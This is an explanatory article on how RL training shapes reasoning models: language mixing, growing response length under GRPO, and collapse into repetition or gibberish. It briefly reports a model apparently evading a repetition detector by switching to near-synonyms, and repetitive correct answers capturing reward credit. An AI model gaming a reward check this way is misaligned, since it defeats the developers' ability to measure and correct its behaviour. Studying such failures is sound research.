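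To see how mixing develops during training, Li and colleagues gave English problems from MATH-500 to checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with GRPO. The proportion of mixed-language responses was 25% at the start, 66% after 400 steps, 58% after 600 and 100% after 1,800. Li and colleagues don't give the sample size, but every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which would fit 64 responses per checkpoint. The overall rise is too large to be chance, but the smaller changes may well be.

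Mixed-language responses scored higher on average than single-language ones at the first four checkpoints. Before training, the averages were 0.44 for mixed responses and 0.28 for single-language ones. At step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher, with 0.61 against 0.56, but a sample of 64 would include only nine of them. By step 1,800, the model had stopped producing single-language responses, so the reward could no longer favour them even if they were better.

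These scores show that mixing and success went together for much of the run, but not that the mixing caused the success.

### Does mixing itself help?

A more direct test is to prevent a model from using one of its languages. Li and colleagues did this with constrained decoding, in which a program blocks certain tokens while the model writes. When they made QwQ-32B-Preview answer Chinese problems only in Chinese, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop.

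By contrast, on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. Li and colleagues suspect that questions like these appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, so the model is better at them in Chinese but habitually switches to English.

Blocking tokens may also cause harm itself. If "undefined" is the model's natural next word and a program blocks it, the model has to continue from a phrase it would not have chosen. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The model may also have learned to rely on mixing during training, even if a model trained in Chinese from the beginning could have done equally well.

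They then compared the model's final answer with and without each individual switch, using both natural switches and ones they forced at points where the model was uncertain between languages. On the Gaokao questions, about 76% of 2,670 cases had no effect on whether the answer was right, about 14% helped, and 10% did harm. Changing any word can send a long solution in a different direction, so a synonym in the same language might also have produced some of these effects.

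Even so, the helpful switches were partly predictable. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether a switch would help, and used it to allow, block or force switches. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points across five splits of the data. Choosing better when to switch may therefore improve accuracy slightly.

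Wang and colleagues used constrained decoding to test whether the benefit comes from mixing languages or from access to a stronger one. They gave logic puzzles to three distilled versions of R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate it. Because languages share tokens, they controlled the script instead. On puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the models did much better when they had to reason in Latin or Chinese characters, and did worst when limited to the script of the question. For Hindi, requiring Latin script raised accuracy by at least 44% in relative terms.

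Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing just one. Adding the original script made the results worse than the best setting. If mixing were useful in itself, one would expect the models to do better with two strong scripts than with one. The test is imperfect because a model restricted to the Latin script can still mix English with French or Spanish.

The cross-lingual collapse experiments also support the stronger-language explanation. Before training, OLMo-2-7B solved 46.4% of GSM8K problems in both English and Chinese, and another 35.8% only in English. After GRPO on Chinese problems, it reasoned almost entirely in English and solved 79.7% in both languages and 9.9% only in English. Most of the improvement was on Chinese versions of problems that the model could already solve in English.

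Wang and colleagues found other patterns that fit this explanation. Models mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and they mixed more on harder problems. Their final answers stayed closer to the language of the prompt than their reasoning did.

Language choice can still matter in ways that a simple ranking misses. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analysed more than 80,000 reasoning texts. Mainly English texts were more often correct, but so were those with accurate switches and a more even mix of languages. Very frequent switching was more common in wrong answers. Such switching might cause errors, or models might switch more when their reasoning is already going wrong.

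*From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) deliberately mixes English and another language within the context of its training tasks. Its analyses suggest that this does more than training on translations to help models apply what they learned in English to questions in the other language. In this case mixing seems to help the model draw on its stronger language, so the two explanations partly overlap.

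### Choosing a language for each question

English isn't the best language for every problem. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave multilingual maths problems to Qwen3-4B and found that, depending on the language, it solved 3% to 9% of them in that language but not in English. Some of this is probably luck, since a second attempt in English would also solve some problems that the first missed.

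Ye and colleagues trained models to choose a language before they start reasoning. They first taught each model to reason in 30 languages, using its own translations of its reasoning on 200 questions. They then had it answer other questions both in English and in another language, kept the better attempt and discarded ties. Training on the kept attempts taught the model which language to use for which question.

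The gains in maths were mostly small. On a multilingual set of grade-school problems, Qwen3-4B rose from 76.6% to 77.7%, and Qwen3-32B from 84.0% to 84.4%. The gains were generally larger on questions about culture. On a test of food customs, Qwen3-4B rose from 73.7% to 78.1%. A model may recall facts about a culture more easily in that culture's own language.

These models stay in one language for each question, so their results support choosing the right language but provide little evidence about whether a foreign word mid-sentence is useful.

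### Foreign words in a commercial model

In tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. OpenAI reported these figures in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card in February 2026.

Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English words in English sentences, much like those in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers. They were also more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, where they are less likely to serve a purpose. A count of non-Latin tokens doesn't separate these two cases, and it misses Spanish and French words. The figures also can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the increase, since the models may differ in many other ways.

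## Why do responses keep getting longer?

Responses get longer partly because extra reasoning helps models solve problems, and partly because common training formulas penalise each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Both effects can occur in the same run, and a graph of average length doesn't distinguish them.

The best-known graph of response length during training comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's average response grew steadily throughout training. For the first 8,200 steps, the developers capped responses at 32,768 tokens. They then raised the cap to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped.

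The timing suggests that the old limit had been limiting the model's performance. A response that is cut off before giving its answer earns no reward for accuracy, so a higher limit could raise the score just by letting such responses finish. The model may also have learned to use the extra length for more reasoning. The jump doesn't show how much each contributed.

DeepSeek's developers link the growth in R1-Zero's responses to habits such as checking earlier steps and trying other approaches. At one point in training, R1-Zero suddenly began to use "wait" much more often. However, Liu and colleagues found similar self-checking in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, when they gave it 500 maths questions. R1-Zero checked itself more often, but the responses in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate. Checking may still help, since a model may check more when a question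 is hard.

### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, then over the responses in the group. If we leave out the KL penalty and some safeguards, each token gets the weight

token weight = advantage / number of tokens in the response

Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 4,000. Dividing the advantage by length gives each token a weight of −0.001 in the shorter answer and −0.00025 in the longer one. The update makes both answers less probable, but it penalizes each token of the longer one only a quarter as much.

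This includes the final token, which ends the response. The update therefore discourages stopping four times as strongly in the short wrong answer as in the long one. Over many updates, the model can learn to keep writing when it is unlikely to get the answer right.

Among right answers, training instead favours short ones, because an advantage of +1 gives each token +0.001 in the shorter answer and +0.00025 in the longer one.

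Liu and colleagues remove both effects by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The table compares the weights for a group of four responses.

| Response | GRPO | DAPO | Constant divisor of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.0001 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −0.0001 | −0.00025 |
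| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.0001 | +0.00025 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | +0.00025 | +0.0001 | +0.00025 |

Only differences within a column matter here, because other settings control the overall size of the update. DAPO weights all tokens in a group equally, but its divisor changes from question to question, so each token counts for less on questions with long responses.

The division by length is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method GRPO was designed to simplify, even though PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the software packs text into fixed-length windows, so dividing by length is the same as dividing by a constant.

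It is unclear whether this bias affected R1-Zero, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length. The developers mention another possible factor, which is how PPO and GRPO apply the KL penalty. PPO subtracts it from the reward at every token, so longer responses tend to lose more in total. With an average penalty of 0.0001 per token, a response of 10,000 tokens would lose 1 point and one of 1,000 tokens would lose 0.1. GRPO instead adds the KL term directly to the training objective, which may remove some of this pressure to keep responses short.

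### Does changing the formula stop the growth?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with GRPO and with their corrected version. Length rose along with the reward in both runs, which suggests that some of the growth was useful. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer as the reward levelled off, but the corrected version limited this growth. The corrected version also made wrong answers on test problems much shorter. The researchers saw a similar difference in length with a Llama model that had extra maths pretraining.

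The corrected version also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so these runs don't isolate the effect of dividing by length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares GRPO's divisor with DAPO's more directly, calculating advantages the same way for both. With GRPO's divisor, training was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and wrong answers became much longer than right ones. Training was stable on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote long reasoning.

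Nohara and colleagues attribute this to how much the responses to a single question varied in length. Early in training, the standard deviation of these lengths averaged 1.10 times the mean for the base model and 0.45 times for the distilled one. More variation in length makes the token weights more unequal, so the same formula can do more harm to one model than to another.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) examines the effects of right and wrong answers separately. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses basic arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target.

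| Training method | Accuracy | Length of right answers | Length of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make right answers more probable | 53.6% | Roughly constant | Roughly constant |
| Also make wrong answers less probable | 65.9% | Slight rise | Fell, then rose substantially |
| GRPO | 71.4% | Slight rise | Fell, then rose substantially |

A fourth model, trained only to make wrong answers less probable, solved none of the puzzles.

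Samineni and colleagues conclude that the growth came mainly from wrong answers, and they find no evidence that it improved reasoning. Their measurements support the first conclusion for this puzzle, but the scores don't show whether the extra length helped. The model whose responses stayed the same length was less accurate than the two whose responses grew. With a smaller model, though, training only on right answers gave 44.0%, against 37.9% for training on both right and wrong answers and 37.7% for GRPO.

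Wrong answers may also have become longer because, as a model improves, the puzzles it still gets wrong tend to be the harder ones, which may need longer attempts. Also, none of these runs used a constant divisor. They show that training on wrong answers contributed to the growth, but not how much of it came from dividing by length.

### The same division can make answers shorter

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) also divides by length, but it can make responses shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, separately with GRPO and GSPO, keeping all other settings the same. Responses grew longer with GRPO and gradually shrank with GSPO.

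Their explanation involves clipping, which stops an update from pushing further on text whose probability has already changed too much. GRPO clips individual tokens, whereas GSPO clips whole responses and so leaves much more text out of the updates. The researchers also let probabilities rise slightly further than they could fall before clipping began. As a result, GSPO clipped more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominated the updates, and dividing by length favours shorter right answers.

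Liu, Yin and colleagues think the bias has little effect in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, but the effects on length may not cancel if wrong answers vary more in length than right ones. This could help explain why responses still grew in the other experiments.

They solve this by multiplying each response's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. Responses then grew faster, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was up to 6.9% higher than with GSPO for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. But when Liu and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, responses grew more slowly. So the division can lengthen or shorten responses, depending on which answers have more influence on the updates.

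The training problems also affect response length. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct's responses got shorter during GSPO training on ViRL39K, a collection of questions about science, charts and diagrams. They got longer when the training data also included a set of maths problems that required more complex reasoning.

Responses can also shrink because of a fault in training, so shorter responses don't always mean that a model has become more efficient. Nohara and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with 16 updates per batch of responses. Responses became shorter, test scores fell, and the training-inference mismatch grew. When they used smaller batches with one update each, responses grew steadily and test scores stayed stable.

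### What happens at the token limit?

A response that reaches the token limit usually has no final answer, so it counts as wrong even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. This should discourage very long responses, but GRPO divides the penalty by the response's length, so the penalty per token is weakest for the longest ones. With an advantage of −1, each token in a 32,768-token response gets a weight of about −0.00003, while each token in a wrong 1,000-token response gets a weight about 33 times as large.

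Raising the token limit helps only if the responses would eventually finish. Many of R1-Zero's probably did. But when Nohara and colleagues doubled the limit from 32K to 64K tokens in tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the share of unfinished responses barely changed. Some of the unfinished responses may have been stuck in repetition, which a higher limit would not fix.

Some developers reduce the reward gradually as a response approaches the length limit. Liu, Yin and colleagues set the limit for their text models at 32,768 tokens and subtracted a penalty that started at 28,672 tokens and rose steadily to 0.3 at the limit. A right answer earned 1, so a long right answer could still score better than a short wrong one.

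### When the reward encourages length

A reward can favour longer responses even when the formula treats every token equally. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about recordings. The model earned reward for right answers and for reasoning that met criteria that another model wrote and checked. Longer reasoning could meet more of the criteria, so this part of the reward encouraged the model to write more.

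To counter this, the researchers added a penalty proportional to the length of the reasoning. The table shows accuracy on MMAR, a test of 1,000 questions about audio.

| Weight of the length penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 64.6% |
| 0.05 | 63.7% |
| 0.10 | 66.1% |
| 0.15 | 65.8% |
| 0.20 | 64.4% |

Yu and colleagues argue that a weak penalty leaves the reasoning too long and a strong one makes it too short. This is plausible, but the differences are small and could easily be due to chance.

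A reward model can also learn to prefer long responses if people or models tend to choose them. DeepSeek's developers tried to prevent this in their reward model for helpfulness by making sure that the preferred and rejected responses in its training data had similar lengths overall.

### Length penalties and their side effects

A fixed charge per token would also penalise long answers to hard problems, which may need the extra reasoning. The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), one of the methods Nohara and colleagues tested, tries to avoid this by charging less when the model rarely solves a problem:

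reward = correctness − β · length · max(success rate, 1/G)

Correctness is 1 or 0, β sets the strength of the penalty, and G is the number of responses in the group. If β is 0.0001 and G is 16, the penalty on a correct 5,000-token answer is 0.45 for a problem the model solves 90% of the time, but only 0.03 for one it solves once in 16 attempts.

A model's success rate on a problem is probably a better guide to its difficulty than the problem's size. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and examined its solutions to puzzles with four numbers. The model was right 92% of the time when it combined the numbers in two pairs and subtracted one result from the other, but only 61% of the time when it divided one number by a combination of the other three.

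Length penalties can discourage good reasoning. If every response in a group is correct, a penalty like ALP makes their rewards differ only because of length. Even a small difference can then produce large advantages, as with DeepSeek's language reward. The longer correct answers get negative advantages, so the update makes them less probable. Another method, DRPO, instead gives more weight to shorter correct answers but always reinforces the longer ones.

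Nohara and colleagues found that strong length penalties reduced accuracy. Shorter responses are faster to generate, so these runs could fit more training steps into the same computing time, but the models still did worse. One ALP run also failed after a sudden rise in the training-inference mismatch. A second run with the same settings finished normally, so the penalty may not have been the cause.

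Leaving long responses out of training does not always keep responses from getting longer. In a method called GFPO, a model writes several responses to each question but learns only from some of them, such as the shortest. Nohara and colleagues trained two models on the 8 shortest of 16 responses. By late in training, both models wrote longer responses than when they were trained without any length control. The researchers had expected shorter responses, as the method's developers had reported. They suspect that leaving out long wrong answers meant that nothing discouraged the models from writing them.

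The problem was easy to miss at first because their software averaged the lengths of only the shorter half of the responses, which made the method appear to work early in training.

### When does more text stop helping?

Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three small models, with different length penalties or none, and compared each version's average response length with its accuracy. In many cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. Tests of code written by one of the models showed the same pattern.

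The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. The best version with an ALP penalty scored 24.7% and averaged about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens for the version without a penalty. Qwen3-1.7B gained less from penalties, and its version without one did at least as well as the best ALP version.

On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four maths tests, both models kept improving as their responses got longer. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 27.4% to 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B-Base's from 13.3% to 21.5%. Longer responses may eventually stop helping on these problems too, but at lengths beyond those tested. The best length therefore depends on both the model and the problems, and a length penalty tuned on easy questions could cut off useful reasoning on hard ones.

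Accuracy still fell at greater lengths when the researchers doubled the token limit, so unfinished responses don't explain the drop. When they asked each model the same question many times, the most common answer was right on more problems as responses got longer, but individual answers also varied more. They suggest that this variation lowered accuracy.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose two versions of a model each answer two problems 16 times.

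| | Shorter responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to problem A | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Right answers to problem B | 3 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Average accuracy | 53% | 50% |
| Problems where the most common answer is right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

On problem B, the version with shorter responses usually gives the same wrong answer. The version with longer responses gives many different wrong answers, so the right answer is the most common one even though it appears only six times. In this example, longer reasoning improves the result of taking the most common answer from many attempts, but it slightly lowers the chance that any single answer is right.

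Taking the most common of several answers also raised R1-Zero's final score on AIME 2024, from 77.9% to 86.7%. Its single answers were therefore often wrong when its most common answer was right. This doesn't show that its responses were too long, because its developers did not report a version trained to write shorter ones. The runs by Nohara and colleagues lasted only 180 to 480 steps, far fewer than R1-Zero's, so the best length for a model trained as long as R1-Zero could be quite different.

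## How does a run end in repetition and gibberish?

In several well-documented collapses, repetitive or garbled text appeared in responses that scored well, and training updates then made it more common. Sometimes the model wrote such text by chance, and in other cases small numerical differences inside the training software helped produce it.

Repetition and gibberish often appear in the same run. When the model is stuck in a loop, it puts almost all its probability on one next token, whereas in gibberish it spreads its probability over many unsuitable tokens. A measure that detects one can therefore miss the other.

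### The Kevin run gave about 15 steps of warning

The run that produced "Okay Amigos" failed slowly enough for its developers to find an early warning sign. The model, QwQ-32B, had four turns at each coding task, and a program tested its code after each turn. The next prompt included the test results, the model's earlier code and short summaries of its reasoning.

Baronio and colleagues tracked the "Not Okay Ratio", the share of responses that did not begin with the model's usual "Okay,". It started to rise around step 48. One response began "Okay Holy crap, I need to get this code optimized". Repetitive and nonsensical output, or "junk", appeared about 15 steps later. It began in the last of the four turns and gradually spread to the earlier ones, and then the model collapsed.

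The last turn may have failed first because its prompt contains the most model-written text. Any oddity in an earlier summary becomes part of the next prompt.

The developers first tried adding a KL penalty, with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, but this slowed learning without making training more stable. They then introduced two changes together: a constant length divisor, which stops long wrong answers from getting a weaker penalty per token, and gradient norm clipping at 0.05.

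The gradient is the list of changes that an update would make to the model's weights, and its norm measures their overall size. If the norm is 0.5, clipping at 0.05 makes every change ten times smaller, which limits the influence of any single extreme batch.

With both changes, junk did not appear until step 100. The result doesn't show how much each change contributed, though Baronio and colleagues describe the clipping as effective. Clipping shrinks a large update without changing its direction, so it should delay a steady drift rather than stop it. Training for the final version of Kevin ended at step 40, which avoided the problem.

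### PURE collapsed within five updates

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster collapse. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 8,000 maths problems using the PURE method. Most of the reward came from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. About 800 problems also had known answers, so a program could reward correct results. In the run that collapsed, they had doubled the process rewards.

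For 360 steps, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, but training stayed stable. At step 361, highly repetitive answers appeared for the first time among those the program marked correct. Some correct answers also hit the limit of 8,192 tokens. By step 365, reward and accuracy had dropped sharply. The researchers made one update per step, so the model collapsed within five updates of the first sign.

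A model can state the right result and then repeat itself until it reaches the token limit. The reward for a correct answer applies equally to every token, so if the solution takes 400 tokens and the repetition fills the remaining 7,792, about 95% of the credit goes to the repetition.

Loops can also suddenly become common because a model that enters one often can't get out. If the chance of entering a loop is 1 in 100,000 at each token, about 1% of 1,000-token responses will contain one. If training raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, about 63% will.

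Cheng and colleagues conclude that the repetitive correct answers caused the collapse. To test this, they gave such answers a reward of 0 instead of 1, but this did not help much. They attribute this to the model learning to repeat itself in ways their program could not detect. The program looked for identical passages, so it missed repetition that used near-synonyms. This is plausible, but the remedy could also have failed because something else was damaging the model and the repetition was only a symptom.

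### How much warning is enough?

| | Kevin | PURE |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | Odd openings, around step 48 | Repetitive correct answers, step 361 |
| Failure | Junk, around step 63 | Sharp drop in reward and accuracy, step 365 |
| Warning | About 15 steps | 4 steps |
| Updates per step | 2 | 1 |

Both runs used 512 responses per step, so the number of responses doesn't explain the difference. The table may understate how much warning there was in Kevin's run, because the junk appeared before the full collapse.

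Odd greetings do no harm in themselves, so they can become common before the output gets worse. But if Cheng and colleagues are right, the repetitive correct answers caused the damage, so they could give very little warning.

Kevin's training runs took several days to complete 40 to 50 steps, so 15 steps probably gave the developers most of a day to react. With only four steps to react, they would need an automatic stop. Cheng and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 50 steps, so the last copy from before the trouble would have come from step 350.

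The "Not Okay Ratio" worked because QwQ-32B had always opened its responses the same way. Developers of another model would need to find another habit that is nearly constant at the start of training. The evidence comes from one project, so it is unclear how often such a sign would give a false alarm.

### Why can a rare token spread so quickly?

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. When an update acts on a token, its direct push on that token's logit is proportional to

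push = advantage × (1 − p)

where p is the token's probability. With an advantage of +1, a token with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.99, about 20 times as much. A stray token in a correct answer can therefore gain much more from an update than the ordinary words around it.

Training lowers a stray token's probability after a wrong answer as strongly as it raises it after a correct one. If the token first appears in a correct answer, it becomes more likely to appear in the next batch. This may be part of what happened in the *CWM* run, where gibberish became more common after some gibberish attempts had succeeded.

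Several methods from 2026 change how much credit each token gets. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) moves credit towards places where the model's choice was close, as measured by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

The method would give less credit to a stray token where the model was nearly certain of a different token. If the two most likely tokens had probabilities of 0.96 and 0.02, for example, the gap would be 0.94, and the method treats any gap of 0.9 or more as leaving the model no real choice. But if they had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, a stray token with a probability of 0.001 would get extra credit in a correct answer, because the gap doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. The method also made answers two to three times longer.

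Lou and colleagues propose a method closer to what is needed here, since it directly reduces the credit that improbable tokens receive. However, both methods rely on the model's probabilities, which the training software may compute incorrectly.

### How can one set of weights give two probabilities?

Most systems for training language models with reinforcement learning use two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM, generates the responses quickly, sampling each token from the probabilities it computes. A training engine, such as FSDP, then recomputes the probability of each token in those responses and updates the weights.

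For any given token, the two engines should compute the same probability, since they use the same weights and text. In practice the probabilities differ slightly, and this difference is called the training-inference mismatch.

One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The two engines add numbers in different orders, and a single engine may change the order when it handles a different number of responses at once.

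*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". Where the inference engine wrote "that", the training engine gave a probability of about 0.56 to a colon and a line break. The two engines agreed almost exactly on most of the other tokens.

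*LongCat-Next*, which describes a model for text, images and audio, reports even larger differences. During training on questions about images, some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and as little as 0.01 in the training engine. The probabilities of the other tokens in the same response differed by only about 0.001 on average.

A feedback loop can start when the inference engine samples a token to which the training engine assigns a very low probability. The rest of the response has to continue from that token. If the response still earns a good score, the update raises the token's logit sharply, because its probability in the training engine is so low. The next batch then contains more such tokens. The developers saw more and more garbled text and a rapid rise in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

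An average can easily hide a large difference at one token. Suppose that in a response of 1,000 tokens, one token differs by 0.39 and the other 999 by 0.001. The average difference is then 0.0014, only 0.0004 more than without that token. The developers therefore discarded a whole response if any token differed by more than a set amount. They also discarded responses with unusually high entropy.

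The mismatch, the entropy and the size of the updates rose together before the reward fell. This fits the developers' explanation but doesn't prove that the mismatch came first, since a model already writing strange text might produce larger mismatches.

### Can the mismatch alone ruin a run?

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* provides the more direct test. Its researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, that gives exactly the same probabilities as the training engine because it uses the same model code and always adds numbers in the same order. They could then compare otherwise identical runs with and without the mismatch.

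The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple method that makes one update from each batch. With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B was also far more stable with VeXact.

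The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, which compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. The training engine can either recompute that earlier probability or use the one the inference engine recorded.

| Engine | Earlier probability | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | The same either way | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM | Recomputed | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665 |
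| vLLM | Recorded | Fell to about 0.4 |

Recomputing the probability hides the mismatch because it leaves out the probability that the inference engine used. Using the recorded probability avoids this, but the update still improves the model as the training engine runs it, and the inference engine may behave slightly differently.

To check this, the researchers measured how token probabilities changed after each update in the first 10 steps of another run. With vLLM, 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction, becoming less probable after a positive advantage or more probable after a negative one. With VeXact, every token moved in the right direction.

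Results were similar with other random seeds, another set of maths problems and a Llama model. This is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin a run. But these comparisons measure rewards rather than the text, so they don't show how often a ruined run ends in gibberish.

### Why some models have larger mismatches

*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines where the differences come from by comparing a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model uses.

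The researchers gave the same text to both engines and compared the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens at 6,000 positions. A log-probability difference of 0.5 means one engine gives a token about 1.65 times the probability the other does.

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Differences above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest difference | 1.00 | 10.47 |

In the mixture-of-experts model, the two engines chose exactly the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. At those positions, 4.5% of the differences were above 0.5, compared with 18.5% at positions where the engines disagreed in seven or more layers.

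The engines' selection of different experts therefore seems to make the mismatch much worse, but it doesn't explain all of it. Even where the engines selected the same experts, large differences were far more common than in the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that differences in expert selection earlier in the text might still have an effect.

Even the small differences in dense models can be harmful. The reward of Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, collapsed with vLLM in the VeXact comparison. Small errors may have been enough to cause the collapse because training continued for more than a thousand steps.

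### Correcting the mismatch

Using one exact engine for everything would remove the problem, but fixing the order of every sum makes text generation slower. Most systems instead keep two engines and adjust the updates. The standard method multiplies each token's contribution by

weight = probability in the training engine / probability in the inference engine

A token with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.4 gets a weight of 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, so it hardly affects the update. If the probabilities were reversed, the weight would be 40 and that single token could dominate the update, so developers usually limit the weight.

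Yu and colleagues compared several corrections on three mixture-of-experts models. Their own method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), caps the importance weight more tightly when the training engine is more confident. With their usual setting, the cap is roughly 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability for the token, so it falls from about 3.1 when p is 0.1 to about 1.2 when p is 0.9. The cap is tighter at high p because the same underlying disagreement between the engines changes the weight less when the model is nearly certain, which makes a large weight there a clearer sign of a fault.

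The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests, in percent.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Different number format (FP16) | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Full weight, no limit | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Weight limited to a fixed maximum | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens with extreme weights ignored | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
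| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS had the highest average each time, but some of its leads were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. FP16, which rounds numbers more finely than the usual format, made little difference here, perhaps because the engines could still choose different experts.

All three models improved even without a correction, so a mismatch does not always lead to collapse. A badly chosen correction can do more harm than none. When the researchers also kept Qwen1.5-MoE's weights from falling too low, its average score dropped to 6.0%, far below its score before training. Capping all weights at 1.13 reduced the average to 8.9%.

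*LongCat-Next* found that weighting corrections only delayed the rise in entropy by a few steps. One possible reason is that the weight applies to the bad token but not to its effect on the rest of the response. If the model writes 500 garbled tokens after one bad token, the two engines may agree closely on the probabilities of those 500, so the garbled tokens keep nearly their full weight. Discarding the whole response removes them too.

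The VeXact experiments support combining the two approaches. Limiting the weights of individual tokens and discarding responses with a large total mismatch gave rewards close to those of the exact engine, although some discarded responses might have been useful. Discarding whole responses is not always enough on its own. When Yu and colleagues tested a version that did only this, Qwen1.5-MoE averaged 31.2%, about the same as with no correction.

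### Rewarding variety and penalising repetition

Some developers try to keep a model from repeating a few stock phrases by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards it for spreading its probability over more possible next words. But the GLM-4.1V team found that the bonus led to garbled text in its model for images and text.

A simple calculation suggests how an entropy bonus can lead to gibberish. Entropy is −Σ p · ln p, summed over all possible next tokens. If the model gives two equally suitable words a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If it instead gives one suitable word 0.95 and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over 100,000 unsuitable tokens, the entropy is 0.77. The second distribution earns a slightly larger bonus, even though the model will now write nonsense about once in every 20 tokens.

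The other obvious remedy is to penalise repetition directly. *MiroMind-M1* uses an adaptive repetition penalty, which reduces the reward for repetitive responses and so can stop a correct but repetitive answer from earning full reward. The penalty works only for repetition it can detect, as Cheng and colleagues found when their model apparently switched to near-synonyms. A stricter detector might catch more of these cases, but it could also penalise a proof that repeats a formula or checks a result twice for good reason.

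Penalising length instead can cause a different kind of collapse. In an early experiment for Kevin, Baronio and colleagues added a length penalty when training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Within 10 steps the model had stopped writing a chain of thought, and its reward collapsed.

### Which warning signs appear first?

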